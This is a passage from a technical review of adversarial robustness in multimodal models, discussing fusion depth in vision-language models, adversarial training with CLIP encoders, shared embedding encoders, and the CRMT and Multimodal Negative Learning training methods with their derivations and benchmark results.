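Models with deeper fusion tend to have fewer broken answers, but the fusion may not be the cause. These models are mostly newer and differ in their training data, and Zhang and colleagues call the trend correlational. They also compare models within the Qwen family, which removes some of these differences. The share of answers broken by any attack fell from 79.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 73.1% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 59.5% in Qwen3.5-9B. But Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both have deep fusion, so the drop between them, which is the larger one, must have another explanation. In the Gemma family, the share rose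 from 85.4% in Gemma3-4B, which has intermediate fusion, to 88.7% in Gemma4-E4B, which has deep fusion.

The models' clean accuracy also differed widely, averaging 34.5% for shallow fusion and 77.7% for deep fusion. Of all 1,500 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered fewer than 1% correctly both without an attack and under every attack, while Qwen3.5-9B did so for about 33%. Even the best of the 18 models therefore lost more than half of its correct answers.

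Fusion depth seems to affect which attack works. The encoder attack broke 16.5% of answers in the deep-fusion models, less than a third as many as the deciding-word attack. Zhang and colleagues also took answers that the whole-answer attack had broken and replaced the features in the language model's early layers with those from the clean image. For some choice of layers, this restored the correct answer in 92.2% of cases with shallow fusion, but in only 25.6% with deep fusion. This is consistent with attacked image features continuing to enter deep-fusion models at later layers. Testing such a model only with an attack on the encoder's output could therefore make it look safer than it is.

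### Adversarial training with a fragile encoder

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, examined whether training can make such a model robust. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose usual image encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They applied adversarial training during instruction tuning, when the model learns to answer requests. They used three-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 and updated the connector and the language model but not the image encoder.

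For comparison, Malik and colleagues replaced CLIP with an encoder of the same size, adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of images and text. The table gives average results before and after a strong attack on the image with a budget of 8/255. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and good models can score above 100.

| Image encoder | Training of the rest | Captions (CIDEr), clean → attacked | Question answering, clean → attacked |
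|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | Standard | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.6% → 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Adversarial | 54.8 → 0.8 | 36.5% → about 0% |
| Robust encoder | Standard | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9% → 25.9% |
| Robust encoder | Adversarial | 92.1 → 43.5 | 49.4% → 30.2% |

With ordinary CLIP, adversarial training badly damaged clean performance and did not improve robustness. Scores under the strong attack were already near zero, so the harm to robust performance is easier to see with a weaker attack at 4/255. On COCO, a captioning dataset, the score under this weaker attack fell from 12.9 to 4.1 after adversarial training.

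A likely reason is that the training couldn't reduce CLIP's sensitivity to small changes in the image. If a tiny change to the image greatly alters CLIP's features, the language model receives features that no longer describe the image. Relying less on CLIP's features can make the language model more robust, but it then also describes clean images less well. Malik and colleagues similarly suggest that training on fragile features disrupts the match between image and language.

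Most of the improvement came from replacing the encoder with a robust one, which raised the caption score under attack from 1.1 to 41.6. Adversarial training of the other parts then added only 1.9 points, although it helped more with question answering. Updating the robust encoder during this stage reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. The type of pretraining also mattered, as an encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, scored just 7.3.

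These results cover one main model design and 500 images per dataset. A method that also makes the encoder robust might work, so the results don't show that adversarial training fails whenever a multimodal model starts from an ordinary encoder. Adversarial training of fusion classifiers is a separate case, which this report covers later with other defences.

### Encoders that share one embedding space

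*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested three shared encoders: UniBind, ImageBind and LanguageBind. Each class has a fixed point in the embedding space, called its centre. The model chooses the class whose centre is closest in direction to the input's features, as measured by cosine similarity.

UniBind supports all six modalities in the study. The table gives its accuracy under AutoAttack. The two-class thermal task used only two of AutoAttack's four attack methods.

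| Input | Clean | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image (ImageNet) | 82.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3% | 20.3% | 12.5% |
| Event camera | 12.7% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Point cloud | 71.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Thermal image | 72.9% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Sound | 70.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% |

(A point cloud is a set of 3D points on an object's surface. An event camera records changes in brightness instead of full frames.)

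Point clouds failed completely at the smallest budget, and sound failed almost completely at the largest. The table doesn't show a clear divide between visual and non-visual inputs, although Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs are especially vulnerable. At 2/255, ordinary images lost a larger share of their accuracy than sound did, and here again the same budget doesn't mean an equally strong attack on each type of input.

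The choice of encoder can matter more than the modality. Under an attack with a budget of 2/255, UniBind classified 20.3% of the UCF-101 videos correctly and LanguageBind 0.4%. However, UniBind's apparent advantage may be due to a weak attack, since its accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew.

To improve robustness, Liao and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a small network on its output for each modality, using adversarial examples generated in advance. The reported gains are large but hard to believe, because in some cases accuracy was higher under attack than on clean data. In one version, thermal accuracy was 74.5% on clean images, 93.0% under attack at 2/255 and 98.6% at 8/255. For point clouds, accuracy was 31.0% on clean data and 61.5% at 8/255.

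Both patterns indicate that the attack was faulty, since an attacker with a larger budget can always reuse a smaller change or make none. Most likely, the small network learned to recognise traces of one kind of perturbation, and the test attacks didn't adapt to this. The results therefore don't establish robustness, but they do show a loss of clean accuracy on point clouds, from 71.8% to 31.0%.

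Each test in this study used one input at a time. The results show how fragile the encoders are, but not whether a clean image would keep a prediction correct when someone attacks the audio.

### What carries over from the margin analysis

The basic link between margins and distance still holds for a language model at the word that decides the answer. In the earlier choice between "guitar" and "violin", the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels in the difference of their logarithms:

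M = log p(guitar) − log p(violin) = (w_guitar − w_violin) · h(x_v, q)

Here w_guitar and w_violin are the last layer's weights for the two words, and h is the list of final features computed from the image x_v and the question q. If L_v is a Lipschitz constant of this margin with respect to the image, an attacker must again move the image by at least M / L_v. L_v serves as the vulnerability indicator.

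The margin in these models can't be split into unimodal margins, because the features h depend on the image and the question together. Neither input has a fixed share, and there is no separate integration factor. The weight given to an input can also change under attack. In VideoLLAMA2, the combined attack raised the average attention score for sound tokens from 9.0 to 29.2.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Let video and sound have margins of 3 and 1, each with a weight of 0.5, for a total of 2. If an attacker lowers the sound's margin to −2, the total is still positive:

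0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5

But if the same perturbation also raises the sound's weight to 0.7 and lowers the video's to 0.3, the prediction changes:

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.5

A bound that treats the weights as constants would not account for this. The bound M / L_v does if L_v covers the whole model, but a useful value of L_v is very hard to compute. Layer-by-layer estimates were already far too pessimistic for much smaller networks. A certificate would also have to cover every possible next word and every wording of the answer.

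Shared encoders fit the earlier analysis much better. If u is an input's feature list scaled to length 1, and k_y and k_j are the centres of the correct class and a rival, also of length 1, the margin is:

(k_y − k_j) · u = ‖k_y − k_j‖ × ζ

This is an integration factor times a unimodal margin. All the modalities use the same centres, so for any given pair of classes they have the same integration factor. If a developer added the cosine scores from several inputs, the additive bounds would apply, and differences in vulnerability would come only from the encoders' Lipschitz constants.

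Fixing the lengths also prevents a model from enlarging its margins just by scaling up its features, although the Lipschitz constants could still grow. It also limits how far one input can push the total, but this gives little protection when clean margins are small. On clean ImageNet images, UniBind's average similarity to the correct centre was only 0.34. If two clean inputs each contributed a margin of 0.2, an attacker could overturn the prediction by pushing the third input's margin below −0.4, and that margin can fall as low as −1.41 when the centres are at right angles.

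A training loss that enlarges the smallest unimodal margin could apply directly to a shared encoder that adds together the scores for each input. For most multimodal language models, researchers would first need to define a score for each input, for example by measuring how the deciding word's margin changes when they remove that input. That score would depend on which other inputs were present, so enlarging it would not give the same guarantee.

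## How margin-based regularisation is trained

Yang and colleagues used the bound they derived to design Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) for the additive model. CRMT restructures the last layer, trains the model with an extra loss that enlarges the smallest unimodal margin, and then adjusts how much each modality counts.

### Separating what a modality learns from how much it counts

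In an ordinary last layer, the directions of a modality's weight vectors determine which features distinguish a guitar from a violin, and the distance between the vectors, called the integration factor, determines how much the modality counts. Because both depend on the same weights, a training step that changes the weights to enlarge a margin can change the integration factor too. It also affects other classes, because moving the guitar vector changes its distance from the vectors of all 30 other classes in Kinetics-Sounds.

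CRMT gives every class in every modality a weight vector of length 1, at right angles to that modality's other class vectors. Write w_m,k for the vector of class k in modality m. The unimodal score is s_m,k = w_m,k · φ_m(x_m), and the model's logit for class k is:

h_k(x) = Σ_m a_m,k · s_m,k + b_k

The new number a_m,k is a trainable weight for one class in one modality. Any two class vectors in a modality are now exactly √2 apart, so training can rotate them to find better features without changing how much the modality counts, which the weights a control.

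One way to keep the vectors orthogonal during training is to store an ordinary matrix V and use (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V as the classifier. This requires at least as many features as classes. ResNet-18, the encoder in most of Yang and colleagues' experiments, outputs 512 features, which is enough for the 309 classes of VGGSound, their largest dataset.

The separation is incomplete because an encoder can still increase its modality's influence by producing longer feature lists. The class weights can also reverse the ranking of classes in the unimodal scores. Suppose the video scores are 2.0 for guitar and 1.5 for violin, and the video weights are 0.8 for guitar and 1.2 for violin. Video then contributes 1.6 to the guitar logit and 1.8 to the violin logit, so its contribution favours violin even though its unimodal scores favour guitar.

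The orthogonal layer is only preparation for the two training steps. When Yang and colleagues used it alone on UCF-101, it did not improve robustness.

### Step 1: enlarge the smallest margin

The first step minimises the cross-entropy loss plus ρ times a margin loss, L1, where ρ sets the strength of the regularisation. This step jointly trains the encoders, the class vectors and the weights a.

In CRMT, a unimodal margin is the difference s_m,y − s_m,k between the scores of the correct class y and a rival k, which is √2 times the distance ζ used earlier. CRMT is trained to make the smallest of these differences, across all modalities and rivals, as large as possible. Training on the exact minimum would be jerky, since each clip would affect only one modality and one rival at a time. Yang and colleagues therefore smooth the minimum with the log-sum-exp function, log(e^p + e^q + …), which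 is slightly larger than the largest of its inputs.

1. Within one modality, the smallest difference is the correct score minus the highest rival score. Replacing the highest score with the log-sum-exp of all the rival scores gives a smooth margin: M_m = s_m,y − log Σ_{k≠y} exp(s_m,k).
2. The smallest M_m is minus the largest value of −M_m. Applying log-sum-exp again gives −log Σ_m exp(−M_m).
3. Making this as large as possible is the same as minimising its negative:

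L1 = log Σ_m exp(−M_m)

CRMT averages L1 over the training clips. With one rival class, M_m equals the true difference. With 30 rivals that have the same score, M_m is lower than the true difference by log 30, or about 3.4, so the loss also lowers the scores of classes other than the closest rival.

The term exp(−M_m) has a simple meaning. It is the odds against the correct class if modality m had to decide alone, using a softmax over its own scores. The gradient of L1 divides its push between the modalities in proportion to these odds:

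| | Sound | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth margin M | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Odds against the correct class, exp(−M) | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Share of the push | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Nearly all of the regulariser's training signal goes to the weaker modality, the one with the smaller margin. If the margins become equal, each modality gets half. Cross-entropy on the fused prediction does the opposite, because when video is the weaker modality, its training signal fades once the sound classifies the clip correctly.

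The derivation of L1 in the paper's appendix contains a slip that could mislead anyone implementing the loss from it. Equation 40, an intermediate formula, has the fraction upside down, which turns the loss into −log Σ_m exp(M_m). With the same margins, that version would give 0.94 of the push to the sound and make the imbalance worse. The final loss is correct in both the main text and the appendix.

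L1 has a drawback when a modality contains no useful evidence. Suppose someone has dubbed a pop song over a silent film of an archer. If the sound has a smooth margin of −3 and the video has one of 2, more than 99% of the push goes to the sound encoder. The song contains no evidence of archery, so the encoder can only memorise the clip.

### Step 2: adjust the weights

The second step freezes the encoders and class vectors and updates only the weights a. With two modalities and 31 classes, that is just 62 numbers. The loss is minus the average, over the training clips, of the guaranteed radius in Theorem 3.5:

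r(x) = [h_y(x) − h_j(x)] / √( Σ_m (a_m,y τ_m,y + a_m,j τ_m,j)² )

Here j is the closest rival, and τ_m,k is a Lipschitz constant for a single unimodal score instead of a margin. The proof follows the same steps as for the earlier bound but limits the change in each class's score separately. A 31-class model therefore needs 31 constants per modality instead of one for each of the 465 pairs of classes. The resulting bound is looser because it assumes the worst case for both scores at once.

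The formula is valid only if the weights are nonnegative. Yang and colleagues allow any real weights, but a negative weight could cancel part of the denominator and make the computed radius too large. Since step 2 searches for weights that make the formula's value large, an implementation should constrain them to be nonnegative.

The guitar clip illustrates what the two steps can do. The table uses the earlier notation, with one integration factor per modality. The size of each improvement is invented.

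| | Before | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video's unimodal margin | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sound's integration factor | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fused margin | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.25 |
| Guaranteed radius, attack on sound | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Guaranteed radius, attack on video | 7.2 | 10 | 8.5 |

Step 1 raises both radii. Step 2 lowers the fused margin, but the radius for the sound rises because the sound's vulnerability indicator falls by more than the margin does. The radius for the video shrinks, but it was large enough that the loss matters little.

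How far would step 2 go if nothing stopped it? With one factor per modality and no biases, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an exact answer. The radius for attacks on both inputs is largest when each factor is proportional to ζ_m / τ_m², and that largest value is:

√( (ζ_a / τ_a)² + (ζ_v / τ_v)² )

Each ratio ζ / τ is the radius that a modality would have by itself. It is 0.5 for the sound. For the video, step 1 raises it from 1.2 to 4, which raises the ceiling from 1.3 to 4.0. Reweighting can't achieve much while one modality is poorly trained, which is why the order of the steps matters. Consistent with this, step 2 alone barely reduced the imbalance between the vulnerability indicators in Yang and colleagues' ablation, although each step improved robustness on UCF-101 and the two together did best.

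In the same calculation, the sound's factor would have to be 1/48 of the video's to reach the ceiling of 4.0, which effectively discards the sound. This is a risk because step 2 has no cross-entropy term to preserve accuracy on the clips that need the sound. The loss also averages the radii, so a gain of 2 on a clip that was already safe offsets a loss of 2 on a clip that the model now gets wrong. Clean accuracy rose in most of Yang and colleagues' tests, so their step 2 probably stopped well short of this, but clean accuracy is still worth measuring as the weights change.

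Errors in the Lipschitz constants also matter, because the best factor depends on the square of the constant. Estimating the sound's constant at twice its true value would cut the sound's best factor to a quarter.

### How the margin can grow without adding robustness

Scaling up every feature enlarges the margins and lowers L1 but, as explained earlier, doesn't change any guaranteed radius. For example, with smooth margins of 3.0 and 0.2, a single rival class and no biases, doubling the features lowers L1 from −0.14 to −0.40.

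Neither of CRMT's two losses penalises this. Cross-entropy has a floor at zero, and its gradient fades as the model becomes confident. L1 has no floor, and the shares of its push always add up to 1, however large the margins are. Once every modality classifies the training clips correctly, producing longer features is an easy way to keep lowering L1. (On a clip that one modality gets wrong, longer features make that modality's margin more negative, which limits the effect earlier in training.)

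Scaling up only the weak modality, however, changes the radii. Suppose the video's margin rises from 0.6 to 2.0 only because its features become 3.3 times longer. Its Lipschitz constant then rises from 0.5 to 1.67. The radius for an attack on the sound still improves from 0.60 to 0.83, because it doesn't depend on the video's Lipschitz constant, but the radius for an attack on the video falls from 7.2 to 3.0.

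The smallest radius has improved only because the model gives the video more weight, which step 2 could have done. The video encoder has learned nothing new, so the ratio ζ / τ for the video is still 1.2 and the ceiling on the joint radius is still 1.3. The ratio ζ / τ is therefore a better measure of progress in step 1 than L1 or the margins.

Step 2 takes the Lipschitz constants into account, so uniform scaling can't produce a false improvement. But with the encoders frozen, it can only reduce the model's reliance on a sensitive encoder, not the encoder's sensitivity.

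A more direct remedy is to limit the encoders during step 1. Scaling each feature list to length 1, as shared encoders do, stops only the growth in length. Spectral normalisation goes further and caps each layer's Lipschitz constant by dividing the layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) applies such limits selectively, depending on whether a layer belongs to an encoder or has another role. Combining such a limit with L1 would close the loophole, but too tight a cap could prevent an encoder from separating similar classes.

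CRMT raised accuracy under attacks of a fixed size. Uniform scaling alone can't do this unless it makes the attack's gradients vanish. An attack on the margin would help rule out vanishing gradients as the explanation.

### What "certifiable" means

Yang and colleagues do not say how they compute the Lipschitz constants in step 2. They define the constant for a margin as the smallest one that limits its "local variation", and they must have estimated the constants somehow, because they publish heat maps of vulnerability indicators. The choice of method affects how far the constants can be trusted. Layer-by-layer limits are valid but overestimate the constants, while slopes measured at the training clips do not give a guaranteed limit.

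The CRMT paper also evaluates CRMT by its accuracy under FGM and PGD, not by certified radii. It plots the share of clips that are safe from perturbations of each size, but only for a model with ordinary joint training. "Certifiable" therefore describes where the training objective comes from, and doesn't mean that a model trained with CRMT comes with a certificate. Zhang and Zhang are more careful about their own radius, which they call a framework for evaluating robustness, not a guarantee specific to their training method.

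For comparison, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports certificates for models that take an image and a text. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a guarantee from how often they get the same answer, so it doesn't need the network's Lipschitz constant. The paper gives each example a certified image radius for a given number of changed text tokens. An example counts towards certified accuracy at a given image perturbation size only if its certified radius is at least that size.

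If the attacker can change a single token, even small increases in the image perturbation rapidly reduce the share of certified examples. The resulting curves include only examples that at least one method could certify against some change to the text, so the share across all examples would be lower.

A comparable figure for CRMT would require non-negative weights, proven upper limits on the Lipschitz constants, and a check of every rival class. Researchers could then report the share of test clips that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least ε.

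### Guidance from the stronger modality

Gong and colleagues developed Multimodal Negative Learning (MNL), a related method for late fusion. It also aims to enlarge the weaker modality's margin, but uses the stronger modality's predictions to do so.

Gong and colleagues found that training the weak modality to copy the strong one can destroy useful knowledge. When they trained a video model to match the predictions from sound, it started to misclassify clips that it had previously got right and the sound model had got wrong. MNL therefore passes on only the strong modality's probabilities for the wrong classes.

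For each training example, MNL first calculates each modality's unimodal confidence margin, which is the modality's logit for the correct class minus its logit for the most probable wrong class. Unlike ζ, this margin isn't divided by the length of a weight vector.

A modality guides the other only if it has both the higher probability for the correct class and the larger margin. With three classes, for example, one modality might give the correct class 0.45 and its closest rival 0.43, while the other gives the correct class 0.40 and each rival 0.30. The first modality has the higher probability but the smaller margin, so neither guides the other on that example. The roles can change from one example to the next.

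The guidance loss for the weak modality is:

L_neg = −Σ_{k≠y} P_k(strong) · log P_k(weak)

MNL treats the strong modality's probabilities as constants, so L_neg changes only the weak modality. The full training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy of the fused prediction, the cross-entropy of each modality's own prediction, and λ times L_neg.

Suppose the sound is the guide, and the modalities give these probabilities for a guitar clip:

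| Class | Sound | Video | Video's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar (correct) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Violin | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Drums | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

L_neg contains only the wrong classes, so minimising it alone would drive the video's probability for guitar to zero. The video's own cross-entropy prevents this. With λ = 1, the sum of the two losses is lowest at the probabilities in the last column. In effect, MNL replaces the video's label of "100% guitar" with a softer one, in which the sound determines how the remaining probability is divided between violin and drums.

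This target is finite, so L_neg, unlike L1, doesn't reward endless growth in the weak modality's margin. It can even reduce a margin that has grown past the target. Gong and colleagues describe the method as suppressing the wrong classes, but this is only partly accurate. In this example, the method strongly suppresses drums, which had too high a score from the video, but keeps some probability on violin. In their experiments on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, the weak modality did end up with a larger margin than under plain late fusion.

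### Results for Multimodal Negative Learning

Gong and colleagues tested MNL with random noise instead of attacks. They applied noise to 50% of the modalities by adding Gaussian noise to images, blanking out text and adding background noise to sound. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs, first for plain late fusion and then for late fusion with MNL.

| Dataset and inputs | No noise | Noise level 5 | Noise level 10 |
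|---|---|---|---|
| MVSA (image, text) | 76.9% → 79.5% | 63.5% → 74.0% | 55.2% → 63.0% |
| Food-101 (image, text) | 90.7% → 92.8% | 68.5% → 75.2% | 58.0% → 62.1% |
| NYU Depth V2 (colour, depth) | 70.0% → 71.1% | 64.4% → 67.0% | 60.6% → 63.8% |
| CREMA-D (sound, video) | 68.0% → 73.7% | 64.3% → 70.4% | 52.4% → 57.3% |

(MVSA contains social media posts labelled by sentiment, Food-101 contains recipes and NYU Depth V2 contains indoor scenes.)

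Accuracy rose in every cell. Some gains are uncertain, especially on CREMA-D, where the baseline's standard deviation at noise level 5 was 6.7 points. The gains on NYU Depth V2 were small, probably because its two modalities are about equally good and neither can do much to improve the other.

These results are evidence of resistance to faulty or noisy inputs, but they say little about single-modality attacks.

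It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from guiding only the wrong classes. On MVSA at noise level 5, guidance on all classes reached 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for MNL and 63.5% for plain late fusion, so most of the improvement over late fusion appeared with either type of guidance. Some of it may come from the cross-entropy losses on each modality, which the ablations don't test without guidance.

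The rule for choosing the guide seems to matter when the noise is strong. At noise level 10 on MVSA, the result was 59.4% when the guide was chosen only by its probability for the correct class, and 63.0% when it also needed the larger margin.

MNL helped less when the model recalculated its averaging weights for every example. When MNL was added to PDF, one such method, accuracy on MVSA at noise level 5 fell from 74.4% to 74.1%. Gong and colleagues explain that these methods give less weight to an unconfident modality, so enlarging its margin adds little to the fused margin.

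The method extends to more than two modalities. On CMU-MOSEI, which combines video, text and sound, accuracy at noise level 10 rose from 45.8% to 55.1%. Gong and colleagues also treated two small language models as separate modalities and averaged their answer logits on maths questions. In that test, MNL improved accuracy by only half a percentage point.

MNL adds no computation when the model makes a prediction. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, each training batch took between 24% and 52% longer with MNL, though they call the extra time negligible.

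### Practical choices

Yang and colleagues don't report their value of ρ, the weight on the margin loss L1, so it has to come from a search on validation data. A value that suits the start of training may be too large later, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks and L1's doesn't. When the fused model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient on the fused margin has a magnitude of only 0.01. With ρ = 0.1, L1's gradients on the unimodal margins still have a total magnitude of 0.1. The search could therefore include schedules that reduce ρ over time. It makes sense to choose by clean accuracy and by robust accuracy under an attack on each modality.

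For MNL, λ = 1 is a reasonable default. Varying it from 0.2 to 2.0 on MVSA changed accuracy at noise level 5 by only about 2 points, with no clear trend. Gong and colleagues switch the guidance on after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), mainly to save time. Starting it anywhere between the first and thirtieth epochs changed the result on CREMA-D by about 1 point.

A developer can repeat CRMT's two steps several times, but one round appears to be enough. On UCF-101, clean accuracy was 78.9% after both one and four rounds. Under an FGM attack of size 2.0, accuracy was 37.4% after two rounds and 37.7% after four.

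L1 and the bound both extend to more than two modalities by adding a term for each modality. With smooth margins of 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1, the shares of the push are 0.03, 0.46 and 0.51, so the two weak modalities get nearly all of it. Yang and colleagues tried the extension on UCF-101 with colour frames, optical flow and the differences between successive frames. All three come from the same camera, so separate radii for them would not cover someone who tampers with the camera.

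The bound behind step 2 holds only if the modalities stay separate until the last layer, whether or not the encoders are transformers. Yang and colleagues used CRMT with a ResNet for video and a separate transformer for sound, which keeps the logits additive. If a transformer mixes the two modalities earlier, step 1 can still enlarge the margins.

Yang and colleagues therefore ran only step 1 on such a model. It made a difference of less than 2 points under attack when they trained from scratch on VGGSound. They saw much larger gains on Kinetics-Sounds with a multimodal transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Step 2 would need the earlier bound with cross terms and estimates of their size.

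## What margin-based regularisation does to clean and attacked accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested CRMT on Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound, which both combine sound and video, and on UCF-101, using colour frames and optical flow. In the main experiments, each modality had its own ResNet-18 encoder. The attacks were FGM and the l2 version of PGD, with a budget of 1.0 for attacks on one modality and 0.5 for attacks on both at once.

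The baseline was plain joint training, which minimises only the cross-entropy of the fused prediction. Yang and colleagues also tested methods that balance the modalities but are not designed for robustness. The most accurate of these on clean data was Gradient Blending, which adds a loss for each modality and weights the losses by how well each modality generalises. Among the methods they tested that are designed for robustness, adversarial training was the strongest. CRMT can also be added to adversarial training.

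### Results on Kinetics-Sounds

| Training method | Clean | PGD on video | PGD on sound | Video removed | Sound removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 64.3% | 61.6% | 11.0% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4% | 65.6% | 15.7% | 48.3% | 43.0% |
| Adversarial training | 65.6% | 63.2% | 36.9% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 68.2% | 32.7% | 56.0% | 59.1% |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2% | 69.8% | 46.4% | 54.7% | 62.6% |

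CRMT beat plain joint training on every measure. Clean accuracy rose by 11.5 points, and accuracy under the sound attack roughly tripled to 32.7%. Higher clean accuracy explains little of the gain under attack. If the attack had made the same share of correct answers wrong as it did with joint training, CRMT would have scored only about 13%.

Under the video attack, the CRMT model scored higher than the jointly trained model only because it started higher. The attack lowered the CRMT model's accuracy by 7.6 points and the jointly trained model's by 2.7 points. The jointly trained model lost less because it made so little use of the video.

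### Why clean accuracy can rise

Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy. To classify perturbed examples correctly, the model may have to give up cues that work well on clean data but are easy for an attacker to change. The drop was severe for the language model that Malik and colleagues trained with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

CRMT trains only on clean data. Its margin loss falls when each modality separates the correct class from the other classes on clean clips, which a good classifier also needs to do. The loss doesn't penalise useful cues for being fragile. This protects clean accuracy but limits how much robustness the loss can produce.

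The scores with one input removed suggest where the extra accuracy came from. With the sound removed, the jointly trained model scored 23.0%. Xu, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise*, trained single-modality models on Kinetics-Sounds and got 52.4% from video and 48.7% from sound. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that joint training developed the sound encoder about as well as training on sound alone would, while the video encoder reached less than half the accuracy it would have reached if trained on video alone.

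With the sound removed, CRMT raised the score by 36 points to 59.1%. With the video removed, the score rose by only 8 points. Some of the first gain may reflect better handling of a missing soundtrack, but most of it probably comes from the video encoder learning to recognise the actions.

### How much of the gain comes from better balance

The margin loss is closely related to the loss in Gradient Blending. Let o_a and o_v be the odds against the correct class when the sound or the video decides alone. The cross-entropy of one modality's prediction is then log(1 + o). Leaving out Gradient Blending's weights, the two methods add these terms to the ordinary loss:

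Gradient Blending: log(1 + o_a) + log(1 + o_v)

CRMT: log(o_a + o_v)

Both terms fall as either modality improves, and both push the weaker one harder. In the earlier example, with smooth margins of 3.0 for the sound and 0.2 for the video, Gradient Blending's term pushes the video about 9 times as hard as the sound, and CRMT's about 16 times as hard. Gradient Blending's push also fades once both modalities are confident, while CRMT's keeps enlarging margins that are already positive.

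Given this similarity, better balance should explain much of the rise in clean accuracy, and later work supports this. On Kinetics-Sounds, Zhang and Zhang report 64.3% for plain concatenation, 76.1% for GMML, which rescales each encoder's gradients, and 77.9% for their own method, SAGG. Xu and colleagues report 65.0% for concatenation, 74.3% for ARL, an earlier balancing method, and 74.8% for their own. *AIM* reports a gain of 7.4 points over joint training. Across seven datasets, *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) found that almost every balancing method beat concatenation trained with a single loss. Methods with no robustness objective have therefore matched CRMT's 75.8%.

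Gradient Blending came closer to CRMT in clean accuracy than in robustness. It improved clean accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with CRMT's 11.5, but improved accuracy under the sound attack by only 4.7 points, compared with CRMT's 21.7. *Uni-Modal Ensemble with Missing Modality Adaptation*, a method designed for missing inputs, shows a similar pattern. In Yang and colleagues' tests, its clean accuracy was 70.0%, about the same as Gradient Blending's, but it scored 31.3% under PGD on both inputs, compared with 46.8% for CRMT.

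However, neither method balances the modalities as well as CRMT, judging by clean accuracy and the scores with the sound removed. GMML would be a fairer control, since its clean accuracy is as high as CRMT's. Zhang and Zhang estimated a mean radius of 0.126 for GMML and 0.073 for concatenation. GMML had larger fused margins and less sensitive encoders, even though its designers weren't training for resistance to attacks. Zhang and Zhang didn't attack any of these models, so GMML might be nearly as robust as CRMT or much less so.

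Results for the same balancing method also vary between papers. Gradient Blending gained 6.1 points over its baseline in the CRMT paper but only 2.3 points in Xu and colleagues' tests. The estimate of how much of CRMT's gain comes from balance is therefore rough.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training alone did better than CRMT under the sound attack, with 36.9% accuracy against 32.7%. The gap is wider as a share of clean accuracy, as the adversarially trained model lost about 44% of its correct answers and CRMT lost 57%.

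Adversarial training also caused almost no loss of clean accuracy in these experiments. It scored 1.3 points above joint training on Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound, and 1.4 points below it on UCF-101. This is probably because the budgets were small, so the model could still use most of the useful cues. CRMT's large lead in clean accuracy therefore comes from better use of the video, rather than from a loss of accuracy under adversarial training.

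Combining the two methods gave the highest clean accuracy on this dataset, 76.2%. Under the sound attack, the combination scored 46.4%, 9.5 points more than adversarial training alone.

The CRMT model was right 59.1% of the time with the sound removed and 32.7% of the time with the sound attacked. Attacked sound was therefore far worse than no sound, and CRMT did not train the model to discount the attacked sound. The gap was smaller for plain joint training (23.0% without sound and 11.0% with attacked sound), but only because that model was already so inaccurate without sound.

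Under adversarial training the order reverses, with accuracy of 26.2% without sound and 36.9% with attacked sound. That model could still extract correct information from a perturbed soundtrack, but its video encoder remained weak. These results are consistent with the training methods, since CRMT strengthens the clean modality and adversarial training makes the attacked one less sensitive. Even the two methods combined scored 16 points lower with attacked sound than without sound, so a system that could reliably detect the attack would be more accurate if it ignored the soundtrack.

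### Results on UCF-101 and VGGSound

The improvement in robustness is much less consistent on the other two datasets. Each cell in this table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD on both inputs, with a budget of 0.5:

| Training method | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF-101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 64.3% → 26.8% | 74.2% → 43.1% | 49.6% → 5.6% |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4% → 34.4% | 78.4% → 20.5% | 52.9% → 17.4% |
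| Adversarial training | 65.6% → 50.7% | 72.8% → 59.8% | 50.9% → 40.9% |
| CRMT | 75.8% → 46.8% | 78.9% → 43.3% | 52.6% → 12.4% |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2% → 60.2% | 75.9% → 60.2% | 53.8% → 41.4% |

On VGGSound, CRMT more than doubled the attacked accuracy of joint training, but only to 12.4%, while adversarial training reached 40.9%. Gradient Blending beat CRMT on both clean and attacked data. One possible reason is that VGGSound has 309 classes, which makes attacks easier. The imbalance between modalities may also be milder there, since CRMT raised clean accuracy by only 3 points.

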